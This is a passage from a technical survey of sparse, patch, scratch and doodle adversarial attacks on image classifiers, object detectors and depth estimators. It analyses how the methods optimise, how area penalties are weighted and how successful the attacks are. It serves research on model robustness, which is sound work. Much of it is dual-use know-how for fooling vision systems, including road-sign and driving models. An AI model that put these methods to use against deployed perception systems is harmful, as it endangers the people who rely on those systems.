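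ATOS can also treat each pixel as its own group, which allows a comparison with larger groups. To produce any wrong label on ResNet-152, it had to change 98 pixels without grouping and 666 with it. To produce the least likely label, it had to change 396 and 1,957 respectively. Across the three models, grouping increased the number of changed pixels by a factor of 2.5 to 7. The papers on StrAttack, GSE and ATOS claim that grouped changes are easier to interpret.

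### Searching for the fewest pixels

Attacks that minimise the number of individual pixels they change give up group structure. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) note in *RLGPA* that finding the smallest set of pixels is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Practical attacks therefore search for a small set without proving that it is the smallest.

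The standard test for attacks that change a fixed number of pixels is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of *Sparse-PGD*, which follows gradients, and the third, Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps the attack. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examined why one attack had not been enough.

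A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but these attacks can make large changes, such as turning a black pixel white. The paper measured the correlation between the predicted and true benefit of adding a pixel. On nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, it was 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were useless or slightly misleading. The gradient was much better at identifying pixels that the attack could drop. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

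The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest swaps:

- It draws new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly, and follows the ranking more closely when it chooses pixels to remove.
- It sets each colour channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum, according to the sign of the gradient.
- It does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, except when it runs out of untried pixels.
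- It accepts a swap only if the true loss improves.

The last rule matters most. When GRS accepted every swap, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images. The complete version came within one point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, and was significantly stronger in 8. It needed less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

Changing 50 pixels, 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, left a standard ResNet-50 correct on only 3.3% of images. On XCiT, a robust transformer, GRS left 26.4% of images correctly classified and sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%, but only 23.4% stayed correct against both, so each attack missed successful changes that the other found. The smallest number of pixels an attack finds is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, and a better search may lower it.

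Zhou and colleagues, also in November 2026, studied a harder setting in which the attacker sees only the model's top label. Their attack, RLGPA, starts from a heavily changed image that already fools the model. It restores the original values in groups and undoes any restoration that stops the image from fooling the model. A small network trained by reinforcement learning sets how the values are grouped and how large the groups are. The groups speed up the search but, unlike those in a group penalty, do not constrain the final pattern.

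In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries per image, RLGPA fooled ResNet-50 on 75.5% of ImageNet images while changing at most 0.5% of the colour values, compared with 29% for the earlier method SparseEvo. SparseEvo could do better with fewer queries. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, with a looser limit of 5%, it succeeded on 90% of images and RLGPA on 24%.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the learned choices in the "reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack" made little difference. The full method ended with a median of 24.5 changed values. A fixed rule that first restored values whose earlier restorations had succeeded ended with 25.5, and the difference was not significant. Keeping the groups fixed throughout raised the median to 128. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the results of past attempts and regrouping the remaining values.

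### From few pixels to a printable mark

The number of pixels in a mark doesn't determine whether anyone can make it. If 50 pixels are isolated, the attacker needs 50 tiny stickers, each in the right colour and aligned with the camera's pixel grid. Suppose a road sign 60 centimetres wide fills an image 224 pixels across. Each pixel then covers 2.7 millimetres of the sign. At twice the distance, a sticker that size fills only a quarter of a pixel, and the camera blends its colour with the surroundings. A slight sideways movement splits it between neighbouring pixels. Even the much larger patches of Karmon and colleagues could fail after a shift of one pixel.

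StrAttack and ATOS penalise groups of pixels, but they can still change each pixel in a group by a different faint amount. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies the group penalty to the mask instead of the colour change, so the strength of the colours doesn't affect the penalty. It divides the image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels, takes the Euclidean norm of the mask values in each square, and adds up the norms. A fully covered square adds 7 to the penalty and a lone covered pixel adds 1, so covering all 49 pixels in one square adds the same amount as covering one pixel in each of seven squares.

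The mask takes values between 0 and 1 during the search. He et al. then add up the values in each square and select the squares with the highest totals until they reach an area cap. They set the mask to 1 in the selected squares and 0 elsewhere. This removes partly transparent pixels and guarantees that each separate piece is at least 7 pixels wide, or 1.9 centimetres on the sign above.

A density term controls how the pieces spread out. It is the standard deviation of the number of covered pixels across 64 equal regions of the image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 64 squares cover 6.25% of the area. The term is 0 if each region contains one square, and 190 if all 64 squares are packed into four regions. Minimising it scatters the squares, the opposite effect to the clustering term that Wei and colleagues used for infrared patches. He and colleagues want a scattered mark because the defence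 they attack covers one part of the image at a time, and no single cover of moderate size can hide all the pieces. The drawback is that the attacker has to place up to 64 small stickers correctly.

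## Penalising the size of rectangles and the ink of drawn strokes

The pieces in DorPatch's mask are large enough to print because the attacker switches whole squares on or off. An attacker can restrict the mark further by choosing it from a family of simple shapes, such as rectangles, closed outlines or pen strokes. A few numbers θ describe the shape, a fixed formula turns them into a mask M(θ), and the attacker solves

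minimise over θ: L(M(θ)) + λ × area(θ)

A rectangle needs four numbers, two for its centre and one each for its width and height. Its area, width times height, changes smoothly with both. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these four numbers replace 50,176 mask entries. A rectangle can't break up into dots, so the loss doesn't need a clustering term. However, the attacker can only make marks that the four numbers can describe.

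This makes the area easy to differentiate, but the attack loss is still hard to differentiate. If the mask includes only pixels whose centres lie inside the rectangle, widening the rectangle by a tenth of a pixel usually adds no pixels, so the mask and the model's output stay the same and the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is to soften the rectangle's edge, so that moving it a little slightly changes the mask values nearby.

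### Ten rectangles with soft edges

Zhu and colleagues used this approach in LDAP, short for "low-detectable adversarial patch". The mask is a sum of ten rectangles. For a rectangle of width w and height h, the mask value at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v from its centre is

μ = φ(2πu/w) × φ(2πv/h)

The function φ(z) is 1 as long as z is between −π/2 and π/2. Beyond that it falls along half a cosine wave, ½(1 + cos(|z| − π/2)), and reaches 0 when |z| is 3π/2. The full loss is

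L_attack + λ₁ × (sum of w × h over the ten rectangles) + λ₂‖t‖₂

where t is the texture that the attack adds to the pixels under the mask. Its norm keeps the patches close in appearance to the original image. To make an object disappear, L_attack adds up the detector's scores for the correct category over all the boxes on the object. Each box counts in proportion to its overlap with the object's true box.

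The best texture and the best rectangles depend on each other. Zhu and colleagues found that updating both at once can make the search unstable, so each step of their attack has two parts. One part adjusts the rectangles' positions and sizes, with the texture fixed, to lower the attack loss and the area loss. The other adjusts the texture, with the rectangles fixed, to lower the attack loss and the texture norm. Both penalty weights rise slightly after each of the 2,000 steps.

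The area loss shrinks a rectangle's shorter side faster, because its gradient with respect to each side equals the length of the other. Under the penalty alone, a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 4 high loses height five times as fast as width at first, and its height reaches zero while it is still 19.6 pixels wide. The attack loss prevents this only where the pixels near an edge reduce it by more than λ₁ each. Once the softened rectangle is narrower than a pixel, it can miss every pixel centre, which leaves the attack loss with no gradient to widen it again.

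This probably explains why the paper observes far fewer patches in the finished attacks than the ten rectangles LDAP starts with. Some rectangles shrink to zero width or height, so the area loss also determines the number of patches, much as a group penalty selects blocks.

### How much a soft rectangle covers

The area loss counts w × h pixels for each rectangle, but the softened mask extends further. Along the width, the mask is fully opaque for a distance of w/2 around the centre. On each side it then slopes down to zero over another w/2. The slope's average value is one half, so each side adds w/4 to the sum:

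w/2 + w/4 + w/4 = w

The same holds for the height, so the mask values add up to exactly w × h. The non-zero region, however, measures 1.5w by 1.5h, or 2.25 times the penalised area. For a rectangle of 20 by 12 pixels, the three areas are:

| Region | Size in pixels | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully opaque core | 10 by 6 | 60 |
| Area in the penalty | 20 by 12 | 240 |
| All pixels with any change | 30 by 18 | 540 |

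Most of the extra region is faint. The part outside the 20 by 12 rectangle makes up 56% of the changed pixels but only 17% of the sum of the mask's values. Cutting the mask off at 0.5 would leave a rectangle with rounded corners, about 95% as large as the penalised area. Width times height is therefore a fair measure of how much a soft rectangle covers, although it substantially undercounts the pixels changed.

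The paper bases its Mean Area Ratio on the "summed areas of the patches" but does not specify whether these include the soft borders, which affects the comparison with hard-edged patches. On the detector Faster R-CNN, LDAP's reported area is 9.36% of the object, compared with 18.57% for a single patch at the object's centre. If the 9.36% is the sum of w × h, the attack could change up to 21% of the object's area, slightly more than the single patch.

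The loss has a similar gap in how it treats strength. Each rectangle has a weight that multiplies its mask values, and the mask sums to w × h only if that weight is 1. The area loss ignores the weight, and the texture norm applies to the texture t before the multiplication. Doubling every weight and halving t therefore gives the same image with half the texture penalty. As printed, neither penalty reliably limits how strongly the attack changes the pixels.

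### Where the smaller area comes from

Zhu and colleagues tested LDAP on 1,454 photographs of people from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. They chose people who were large in the picture, unobstructed, and correctly found by all four detectors. For comparison, they placed hard-edged patches in fixed positions and enlarged them until the attack worked. The table gives the average patch area as a percentage of the object's area:

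| Patches | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at the centre | 18.57 | 21.01 | 7.17 | 8.17 |
| Two, left and right | 18.41 | 19.85 | 9.02 | 7.51 |
| Two, upper and lower | 14.72 | 16.58 | 8.89 | 8.42 |
| Four, one in each quarter | 12.82 | 15.81 | 9.59 | 6.96 |
| Seven on limbs and abdomen | 10.12 | 11.40 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| LDAP | 9.36 | 9.70 | 6.39 | 5.61 |

LDAP has the smallest area on every detector, but much of the reduction comes from spreading the patches out. On Faster R-CNN, seven fixed patches already reduce the area from 18.57% to 10.12%. On SSD, however, a single central patch beats all the other fixed layouts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SSD is more sensitive to the middle of the object.

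The learned rectangles that Zhu and colleagues examined did not connect, although the team had expected several to join up and approximate irregular shapes. The team concludes that spreading the patches out may save more area than giving them complex outlines.

The advantage of learning the positions is clearer when nobody has worked out a good layout beforehand. The seven-patch layout is specific to the human body. LDAP needed to cover 4.67% of a car's area to hide it from Faster R-CNN in driving videos, compared with 8.37% for four fixed patches and 17.42% for one.

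A different attack loss explains little of the gain on Faster R-CNN. When Zhu and colleagues used LDAP's attack and texture losses with a single fixed patch, the area was still 17.70%. But the loss matters a great deal once the rectangles can move. On Mask R-CNN, the area was 9.70% with the overlap-weighted loss, 14.49% when all boxes counted equally, and 19.99%, hardly better than a single fixed patch, when the loss considered only the box with the highest confidence. As the attack suppresses that box, another becomes the most confident and pulls the rectangles towards a new position. On YOLOv3, the same change raised the area from 5.61% to 12.99%, well above the 8.17% for the fixed central patch.

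The number of rectangles matters up to a point. These are the results for hiding people from Faster R-CNN:

| Rectangles at the start | Area, % of object | Success with at most 10% of the object covered | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.8 | 22% | 361 seconds |
| 10 | 9.36 | 64% | 370 seconds |
| 15 | 9.31 | 69% | 415 seconds |

Going from five to ten rectangles reduced the average area by 41%, but going from ten to fifteen made almost no difference. On the driving videos, the area fell from 6.34% to 4.67% and then to 4.21%. Some rectangles disappear during the search, so starting with more lets the search cover more positions. Starting with too few can increase the total area, even though each rectangle adds to the penalty.

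Moving a detector's box takes more area than removing it. To shift Faster R-CNN's box sideways until it overlapped the true box by less than half, LDAP had to cover 13.85% of the object, and a single central patch had to cover 26.14%. Zhu and colleagues ran all these tests digitally and optimised the patches separately for each image, so these figures don't estimate how large a printed patch would need to be.

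### Sharper edges and other outlines

The wide soft border is a choice that other attacks avoid. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, attack networks that estimate distances from a single photograph. They put a patch on a car to make it appear further away. Their rectangular mask multiplies a factor for the rows by a similar factor for the columns. The factor for row i is

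½ [1 − tanh(i − t) × tanh(i − b)]

where t and b are the positions of the top and bottom edges. The factor is close to 1 between the edges and close to 0 elsewhere. One pixel outside an edge it is 0.12, and two pixels outside it is 0.02, however large the rectangle is. The mask's sum, which Zhao and colleagues use as the area loss, therefore nearly equals the number of pixels the patch noticeably changes. The drawback is that the gradient only carries information from a few pixels around each edge, whereas the edges in LDAP respond to a band half as wide as the rectangle.

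They also use quadrilaterals, which need four more numbers for the slopes of the sides, and circles. For a circle of radius R, they compute 1 − d²/(2R²) at distance d from the centre, replace negative values with 0, and round the result to 0 or 1, so the model receives a hard-edged disc of radius R. They skip the rounding when computing gradients. The unrounded disc covers twice the area of the rounded one, but the values of each add up to πR², so the area loss still has the correct gradient with respect to R.

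Zhao and colleagues compared several ways to shape a patch while holding its area at a ninth of the region available on the car. The average error in the car's estimated distance was:

| Method | Distance error |
|---|---|
| Rectangle with learned shape and position | 19.18 metres |
| Fixed rectangle | 16.53 metres |
| Pixel-by-pixel mask, blurred to gather the pixels | 14.31 metres |
| Texture first, shape afterwards | 2.93 metres |

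The pixel-by-pixel mask can in principle take any shape, yet it did worse than a rectangle in a fixed position. Zhao and colleagues report that the scattered pixels were difficult to gather into one closed shape. This supports restricting the mark to simple shapes, at least when it must end up in one piece. The method in the last row optimises a texture for the whole car and then searches for a piece to cut out of it. It fails because the texture was not optimised for that piece, which is also a reason for LDAP to keep alternating between texture and shape.

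The choice among simple shapes mattered less. Quadrilaterals, rectangles and circles all gave errors between 19.18 and 19.27 metres when the goal was to make the car look further away. When the goal was to blend the car into the background, rectangles gave an error of 9.54 metres and the other two about 11.7.

Closed curves allow more varied outlines. Yong and colleagues describe the outline of their infrared patch as a sum of rotating terms, with a complex coefficient c_k for each whole-number frequency k from −6 to 6. The coefficient c₀ sets the centre, c₁ and c₋₁ set a basic ellipse, and the others add finer detail. If the curve doesn't cross itself, its area has a simple formula:

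area = π × |sum of k|c_k|² over all k|

The formula fails for a figure of eight because the two loops run in opposite directions and their areas cancel out. An optimiser could therefore draw two large loops with almost no penalty. Yong and colleagues instead use the average value of the rendered mask, which counts both loops. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) also applies an area term to a rendered mask, but its mask marks the part of the image that stays visible, so the search for the smallest damaging cover rewards a larger mask.

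An area penalty does not keep an outline smooth. A long, thin spike reaches distant pixels but adds little area, so the penalty hardly discourages it. Yong and colleagues therefore add a separate term that penalises the coefficients for fine detail when they grow too large compared with the basic ellipse. Without this term, the outlines can become jagged and hard to cut out.

### Scratches with a limited length

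Strokes turn this cheapness of long, thin shapes into an advantage. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, fooled classifiers with thin coloured lines, and Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, developed the idea further. Their scratches are one pixel wide and follow Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points. With three control points, the curve is

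B(s) = (1 − s)²P₀ + 2(1 − s)sP₁ + s²P₂, for s from 0 to 1

A scratch starts at P₀, ends at P₂ and bends towards P₁. Six coordinates and three colour values describe it completely, however many pixels it covers.

Giulivi and colleagues cap the area instead of penalising it. Their search proposes curves without using gradients, and if a curve is too long or leaves the permitted region, the attack keeps only a connected piece that satisfies both limits. Every image sent to the model therefore respects the cap. Any piece of a Bézier curve is also a Bézier curve, so the same nine numbers can describe the shortened scratch. However, the search records the model's response with the curve it originally proposed, not the shortened one.

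On ImageNet photographs, three scratches of at most 133 pixels each made ResNet-50 give a wrong label in 97.9% of cases. They changed 332 pixels on average, or 0.7% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The best earlier square patches in Giulivi and colleagues' comparison, also found without gradients, changed 400 pixels and succeeded in 79.5% of cases. An attack that could change any 400 pixels, however scattered, succeeded in 99.9%. Requiring the pixels to form three curves therefore lowered the success rate by only two percentage points. The difference was much larger with a limit of 50 pixels, where a single scratch succeeded in 55.8% of cases and scattered pixels in 83.9%. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that such a short scratch lacks the features that make scratches effective.

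Dividing the same limit on total length among more scratches raised the success rate, up to three scratches. With the limit at about 400 pixels, one scratch succeeded in 89.6% of cases, two in 96.6%, and three, four or five in 97.9%. But the single scratch changed only 187 pixels on average, because most of the candidate curves were shorter than the limit. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more scratches from the effect of more ink.

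It is less clear that the strokes need to be curved. Jere and colleagues reported that two curved scratches fooled an ImageNet classifier on 70% of images and two straight ones on 33%, and they suggested that curves work better because the model uses shape. In the later work by Giulivi and colleagues, three straight scratches succeeded in 96.3% of cases, close to the 97.9% for curved ones. The later attack was much stronger overall, so the earlier gap may be partly due to a weak search.

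The share of an image that a stroke covers also depends on the image's resolution. A line one pixel wide across the full width of an image covers 0.45% of it at 224 by 224 pixels and 3.1% at 32 by 32. This is one reason three curved scratches in the 2019 study covered 1.3% of an ImageNet picture but 7.5% of a small CIFAR-10 picture.

### Penalising the ink of a doodle

Nara and Matsui replaced the gradient-free search with gradient descent and the cap with an area penalty. Their *Adversarial Doodles* are black Bézier curves, 1.5 pixels wide, with four control points each. One curve has eight adjustable numbers and three have 24. The number of curves, their width and their colour are fixed, so the attack can only move the control points.

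To compute gradients, the attack needs a rasteriser, a program that turns curves into pixels, whose output changes smoothly as the control points move. It uses the one Li, Lukáč and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning*. A point belongs to a stroke if its distance from the curve is at most half the stroke's width, here 0.75 pixels. Whether a point belongs changes abruptly at the stroke's edge, but a pixel is a small square, and the share of it that the stroke covers changes gradually as the edge moves. If the stroke covers 30% of a pixel and its edge advances by a tenth of the pixel's width, the share becomes 40%. Graphics programs already use this share to draw smooth-looking edges, a technique called anti-aliasing.

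A program can estimate how much of a pixel a stroke covers by testing many points within the pixel, but each test gives 0 or 1, so differentiating the tests in the ordinary way gives a gradient of zero. Li and colleagues therefore take separate samples along the stroke's boundary, because the covered area changes only where the boundary moves. They also offer a slightly faster approximate method based on the distance to the nearest curve.

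The area term is the L1 norm of the doodle's rasterised mask. Nara and Matsui write the mask as zeros and ones, but the rasteriser gives fractional values at the edges. The L1 norm therefore measures the area the ink covers, while the L0 norm would count every pixel the ink touches. For example, a horizontal stroke 100 pixels long and 1.5 pixels wide has an area of 150 pixels but touches two or three rows, which contain 200 or 300 pixels.

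A stroke of length ℓ and width b with rounded ends covers

bℓ + πb²/4

pixels, provided that it does not bend sharply or cross itself. With b fixed at 1.5, each pixel of length adds 1.5 pixels of ink, and the rounded ends together add 1.8. Three separate curves of 100 pixels each cover 455 pixels, or 0.9% of an image of 224 by 224. Even three straight strokes from corner to corner would cover less than 3%. The fixed width and number of curves thus keep the footprint small before the area term has any effect.

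Because the width cannot change, the area term can reduce the ink in only three ways:

- A curve can become shorter. Removing ten pixels of length saves 15 pixels of ink.
- Curves can overlap, since the mask counts the shared ink once. Two strokes that cross at a right angle save only about 2 pixels, but a stroke that lies entirely on top of another adds nothing. (LDAP's area loss counts overlapping rectangles twice, which pushes them apart.)
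- Part of a curve can leave the image, where the rasteriser draws no pixels and the penalty counts none.

A curve inside the image cannot vanish as LDAP's rectangles can, because it still leaves a dot of 1.8 pixels when all its control points meet. The area term also doesn't measure how much of the picture a doodle spans, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee a compact drawing. A circle drawn with a stroke 100 pixels long encloses an area of roughly 800 pixels, but it uses only about 150 pixels of ink and gets the same penalty as a straight line of that length.

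### How often the doodles work

Nara and Matsui tested the attack on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. They attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and chose 400 correctly classified images for each. A doodle counted only if it caused a wrong label under all ten random transformations in a check, which simulate the misplacement to expect when a person copies it. The area term came into the loss after the first such success. The computer-drawn doodles succeeded on this many images:

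| Model | One curve | Three curves |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64 of 400 (16%) | 247 of 400 (62%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 53 of 400 (13%) | 171 of 400 (43%) |

Adding two curves to the first produced 183 more successes on ResNet-50. In the one-curve test, a perfect search would have found any single curve that was enough to fool the model on those images. Most of the gain probably comes from curves working together, although some may come from better luck in the search. ViT-B/32 appears somewhat harder to fool, but the two models were tested on different sets of images.

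The success rates are far below the 97.9% for three scratches, but the tasks differ. The scratches could use eight strong colours, needed to work in only one exact position, and were tested on a classifier with 1,000 labels, many of them similar. Nara and Matsui chose Caltech-101 partly to avoid having so many similar labels, which make it easy to cause a mistake. Limiting the scratches to shades of grey reduced their success rate from 97.9% to 92.4%.

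The paper reports neither the average area of the doodles nor a test without the area term, so readers cannot tell how much the penalty reduced the ink. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some doodles still destroy the meaning of the picture. A few strokes can do this if they cover the detail that identifies the object, because a penalty on total ink weights those pixels the same as all others.

The search also depends on where the curves start. A thin stroke gets gradients only from the pixels along its edges, so the gradients cannot guide it to a better position on the other side of the image. Nara and Matsui note that the rasteriser easily leads to local optima, where no small movement helps, and they allow up to three random starts per image. Each run of 10,000 updates takes about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, so one setting on 400 images takes 200 to 600 hours. A newer renderer could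 make it faster to repeat the experiment without the area term. *Bézier Splatting for Fast and Differentiable Vector Graphics Rendering* reports drawing open curves 30 times as fast as the rasteriser of Li and colleagues, and computing their gradients 150 times as fast. The attack as a whole would speed up by less, because it must also run the classifier at every step.

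## How strong the penalty should be and when to apply it

There may be no value of the penalty weight λ that produces a mark of the size an attacker wants. The second column below gives the loss of the best attack at each footprint on one image, using numbers made up for illustration. The remaining columns add λ times the footprint, in percent, to that loss.

| Footprint | Attack loss | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
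|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| 1% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 0.35 | **0.80** | 1.10 |
| 4% | 0.1 | **0.30** | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The total is lowest at 4% of the image when the weight λ is below 0.1, at 3% when λ is between 0.1 and about 0.27, and at 0% above that. No weight makes the total lowest at 1% or 2%. A 2% mark has a lower total than a 3% mark only if λ exceeds 0.4, but it has a lower total than an empty mask only if λ is below 0.2. If the attack works once the loss is 0.65 or less, the smallest successful mark covers 2% of the image, but the smallest one the penalty can produce covers 3%. Capping the area at 2% gives the smaller mark.

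The difficulty comes from the shape of the trade-off curve. At a footprint of 2%, the attack loss is 0.6, which is above the 0.47 given by a straight line between the 0% and 3% points. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to raising a line of slope −λ from below until it touches the curve, and such a line can't touch a point that lies above a line between two others. Every point can be reached with some fixed weight only if the curve has no such points, which means it is convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same failure occurs in the smooth problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. The weighted sum always has its minimum at an end of the range, but the solution lies inside it. They also point out that checking the curve's shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

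We have some reason to expect attack curves of this shape, because classifiers compute probabilities from scores that behave like log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the true label starts at 99%, which is a log-odds of 4.6, and each percent of the image covered lowers the log-odds by 2. The probability then falls from 0.99 to 0.93, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.03, close to the losses in the table. Covering the first percent barely changes the probability, even though it lowers the log-odds as much as each later percent does.

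### Where the search starts

Gradient descent doesn't compare all sizes. It takes small steps from its starting point. Consider a search in the example above that changes the footprint by one percentage point whenever this lowers the total:

- Starting from an empty mask with λ = 0.2, it never moves, because the first percent lowers the attack loss by 0.05 and adds 0.2 to the penalty. The lowest total, at 3%, is out of reach.
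- Starting from 4% with λ = 0.3, it shrinks the mark to 3% and stops, although an empty mask has a lower total.
- Starting from 4% with λ = 0.45, it shrinks the mark all the way to nothing. On the way it passes through 2%, the smallest success.

*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) compares gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane, where changing the weight changes the tilt. When the trade-off curve is concave, changing the weight only changes how many starting points lead to each end of the curve. The attacker can therefore gain by applying the area penalty only after finding a working mark, and by saving good marks along the way.

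A local search can also stop at an intermediate size. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a paper on structural design, notes that a weighted sum can still approximate non-convex parts of the curve if the search stops at local optima. An attack could stop at one too, if no small movement of a stroke or an edge lowered the total. The mark's size would then depend on the starting point as well as on λ.

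### Changing the weight during the search

Even with a convex curve, one weight doesn't suit all images. Zhu and colleagues raise the weights in LDAP after every step because objects differ in size. If one object is half as wide and half as high as another, a patch that covers the same share of it has a quarter of the pixels. Each pixel contributes four times as much to the attack, so λ must be four times as large to give the same trade-off. If the example above describes the larger object, weights between 0.1 and 0.27 select the 3% mark. The range for the smaller object is 0.4 to 1.07, so no single weight works for both.

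A rising weight can pass through the useful range for each object in turn. LDAP's area and texture weights both start at 0.01 and rise by 0.0001 per step, reaching 0.21 after 2,000 steps. The algorithm printed in the paper returns the patches from the last step without checking that they still work, so a weight that rises too far could undo a successful attack. The reported average areas are for success rates of at least 95%, which suggests that this seldom happened or that the actual program saved earlier successes. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the rising weight with a fixed one, so its benefit is unknown.

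*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* goes in the opposite direction, starting with a weight so high that hardly anything changes and lowering it until the attack succeeds. A slight decrease in the weight can make the number of changed values jump, much as the best footprint in the example jumps from 0% to 3%, and the search could then overshoot the smallest change that succeeds. The attack therefore also limits how many more values can change in each round.

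In targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, the complete method changed an average of 2,889 of 268,203 colour values. Without the limit on growth and an extra step that strengthens the changes already made, it changed 16,343. A version that instead searched for the best weight by repeated trial changed 13,582, almost five times as many as the complete method. All three versions always succeeded. The experiment did not test the growth limit and the extra step separately, so the limit's contribution is unclear.

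*AutoAdversary* (2022) sets the weight to a constant plus an amount proportional to the share of mask entries currently above 0.5, so the penalty acts more strongly on a large mask than on a small one. This is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of the footprint, which can select sizes that a fixed weight cannot. In the example, a penalty of 0.09 times the squared footprint gives totals of 1.00, 1.04, 0.96, 1.01 and 1.54, with the lowest at a footprint of 2%. The attacker still has to tune the coefficient, since only values between 0.08 and 0.1 select that size.

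### Waiting for a first success

Nara and Matsui leave the area term out until the attack has worked once. Each of the 10,000 updates to a doodle has four steps:

1. Apply ten random transformations to the doodle and add up the logarithms of the true label's probability under each.
2. If an earlier doodle has already passed the check in step 4, add the area term, which is the inked share of the image multiplied by a weight of 1.
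3. Move the control points to lower the sum.
4. Check the new doodle under ten fresh transformations. If the classifier gives a wrong label every time, and the doodle is no larger than the smallest success so far, save it.

Nara and Matsui report that pursuing both goals at once often failed to fool the classifier, even after many updates, but they give no figures. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks road signs with patches along their edges, describes a similar problem with texture penalties. They hinder the attack if they are too strong at the start, and leave the patch conspicuous if they are too weak later. The paper therefore phases them in during training.

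The size of the terms in the doodle loss helps to explain why the delay matters. For three curves of 100 pixels each, the area term is 0.009, and removing a third of the ink lowers the loss by 0.003. The table compares this with the benefit of a small improvement in the attack, one that lowers the log-odds of the true label by 0.1:

| True label's probability | Sum of ten logarithms | Fall in loss from the small improvement |
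|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.01 | 0.001 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | −6.9 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −12.0 | 0.7 |
| 1% | −46.1 | 1.0 |

At 99.9%, removing a third of the ink lowers the loss more than the small improvement does, so an area term could hinder the search. At 99%, the improvement lowers the loss about three times as much as removing the ink does, and at 30%, more than 200 times as much. The area term is therefore strongest relative to the attack loss when Nara and Matsui leave it out, and it has little influence by the time they add it.

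*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses a different attack loss to avoid this imbalance. The method minimises the number of colour values changed, so it doesn't produce a compact mark. Its attack loss is at least 1 while the classifier gives the right label and exactly 0 when it gives a wrong one. The penalty, a smooth approximation of the share of values changed, is between 0 and 1. A successful attack therefore always has a lower total than a failed one, and among successful attacks, the one with the smallest penalty has the lowest total. In the example, a loss built this way would select the 2% mark without tuning λ.

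While the attack is succeeding, only the penalty has a gradient, and when it fails, the attack loss drives the updates. The method also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold after a success, lowers it after a failure, and keeps the sparsest successful attack. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models they attacked. By contrast, the doodle loss still rewards lowering the true label's probability long after the model's prediction is wrong, and the area term still applies when later doodles fail.

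### How much the area term shrinks the doodles

A doodle can become smaller because the area term moves its control points, or because the algorithm saves the smallest successful doodle out of many. No test leaves out the area term, so we can only infer how much each contributes.

Most of the shrinking seems to come from saving the smallest successful result. With ten logarithms in the sum, removing a third of the ink lowers the total only if the true label's probability rises by less than 0.03% of its value, for example from 30% to less than 30.01%. The area term can therefore remove little except ink that hardly affects the classifier, such as a stroke over pixels that are already black. It may remove such ink quickly, because the Adam optimiser scales each coordinate's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a control point that affects only the area can move as fast as any other.

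The search produces up to 10,000 doodles, and their sizes vary as the curves move. Suppose the sizes of the successful ones vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. Even without a penalty, the smallest of 100 independent successes would then be about 25% smaller than average. The real effect is probably weaker because consecutive doodles are similar.

Saving the smallest success also favours doodles that pass the check by luck. A doodle that works under 80% of transformations passes all ten tests only 11% of the time. But if the search stays close to it for 100 updates, one of those versions will almost certainly pass. Repeating the experiment with the area term's weight set to zero and the same saving rule would separate the effect of the area term from that of the rule. Checking the saved doodles again under many new transformations would show how many had passed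 by luck.

### Choosing between a penalty and a cap

Wei and colleagues keep their penalty weights fixed and rely on the stopping rule to limit the final size of their infrared patch. The search starts from a random mask over the person and ends at the first mask that meets the limits on both size and detector confidence. Masks can exceed the size limit before then, so the limit doesn't hinder the early search. Stopping there can also preserve a successful mask that the penalty would have shrunk until it failed. But the search never looks for a smaller mask than the first one that qualifies.

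*PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on driving systems that use multimodal language models, shrinks its mask without an area penalty. It builds up a score for each part of the image from the gradients, and the mask covers the parts that score above a threshold. The threshold rises at each step until the area is below a set limit. This lets the attacker choose the final size directly, but the mask stops shrinking there even if a smaller one would work.

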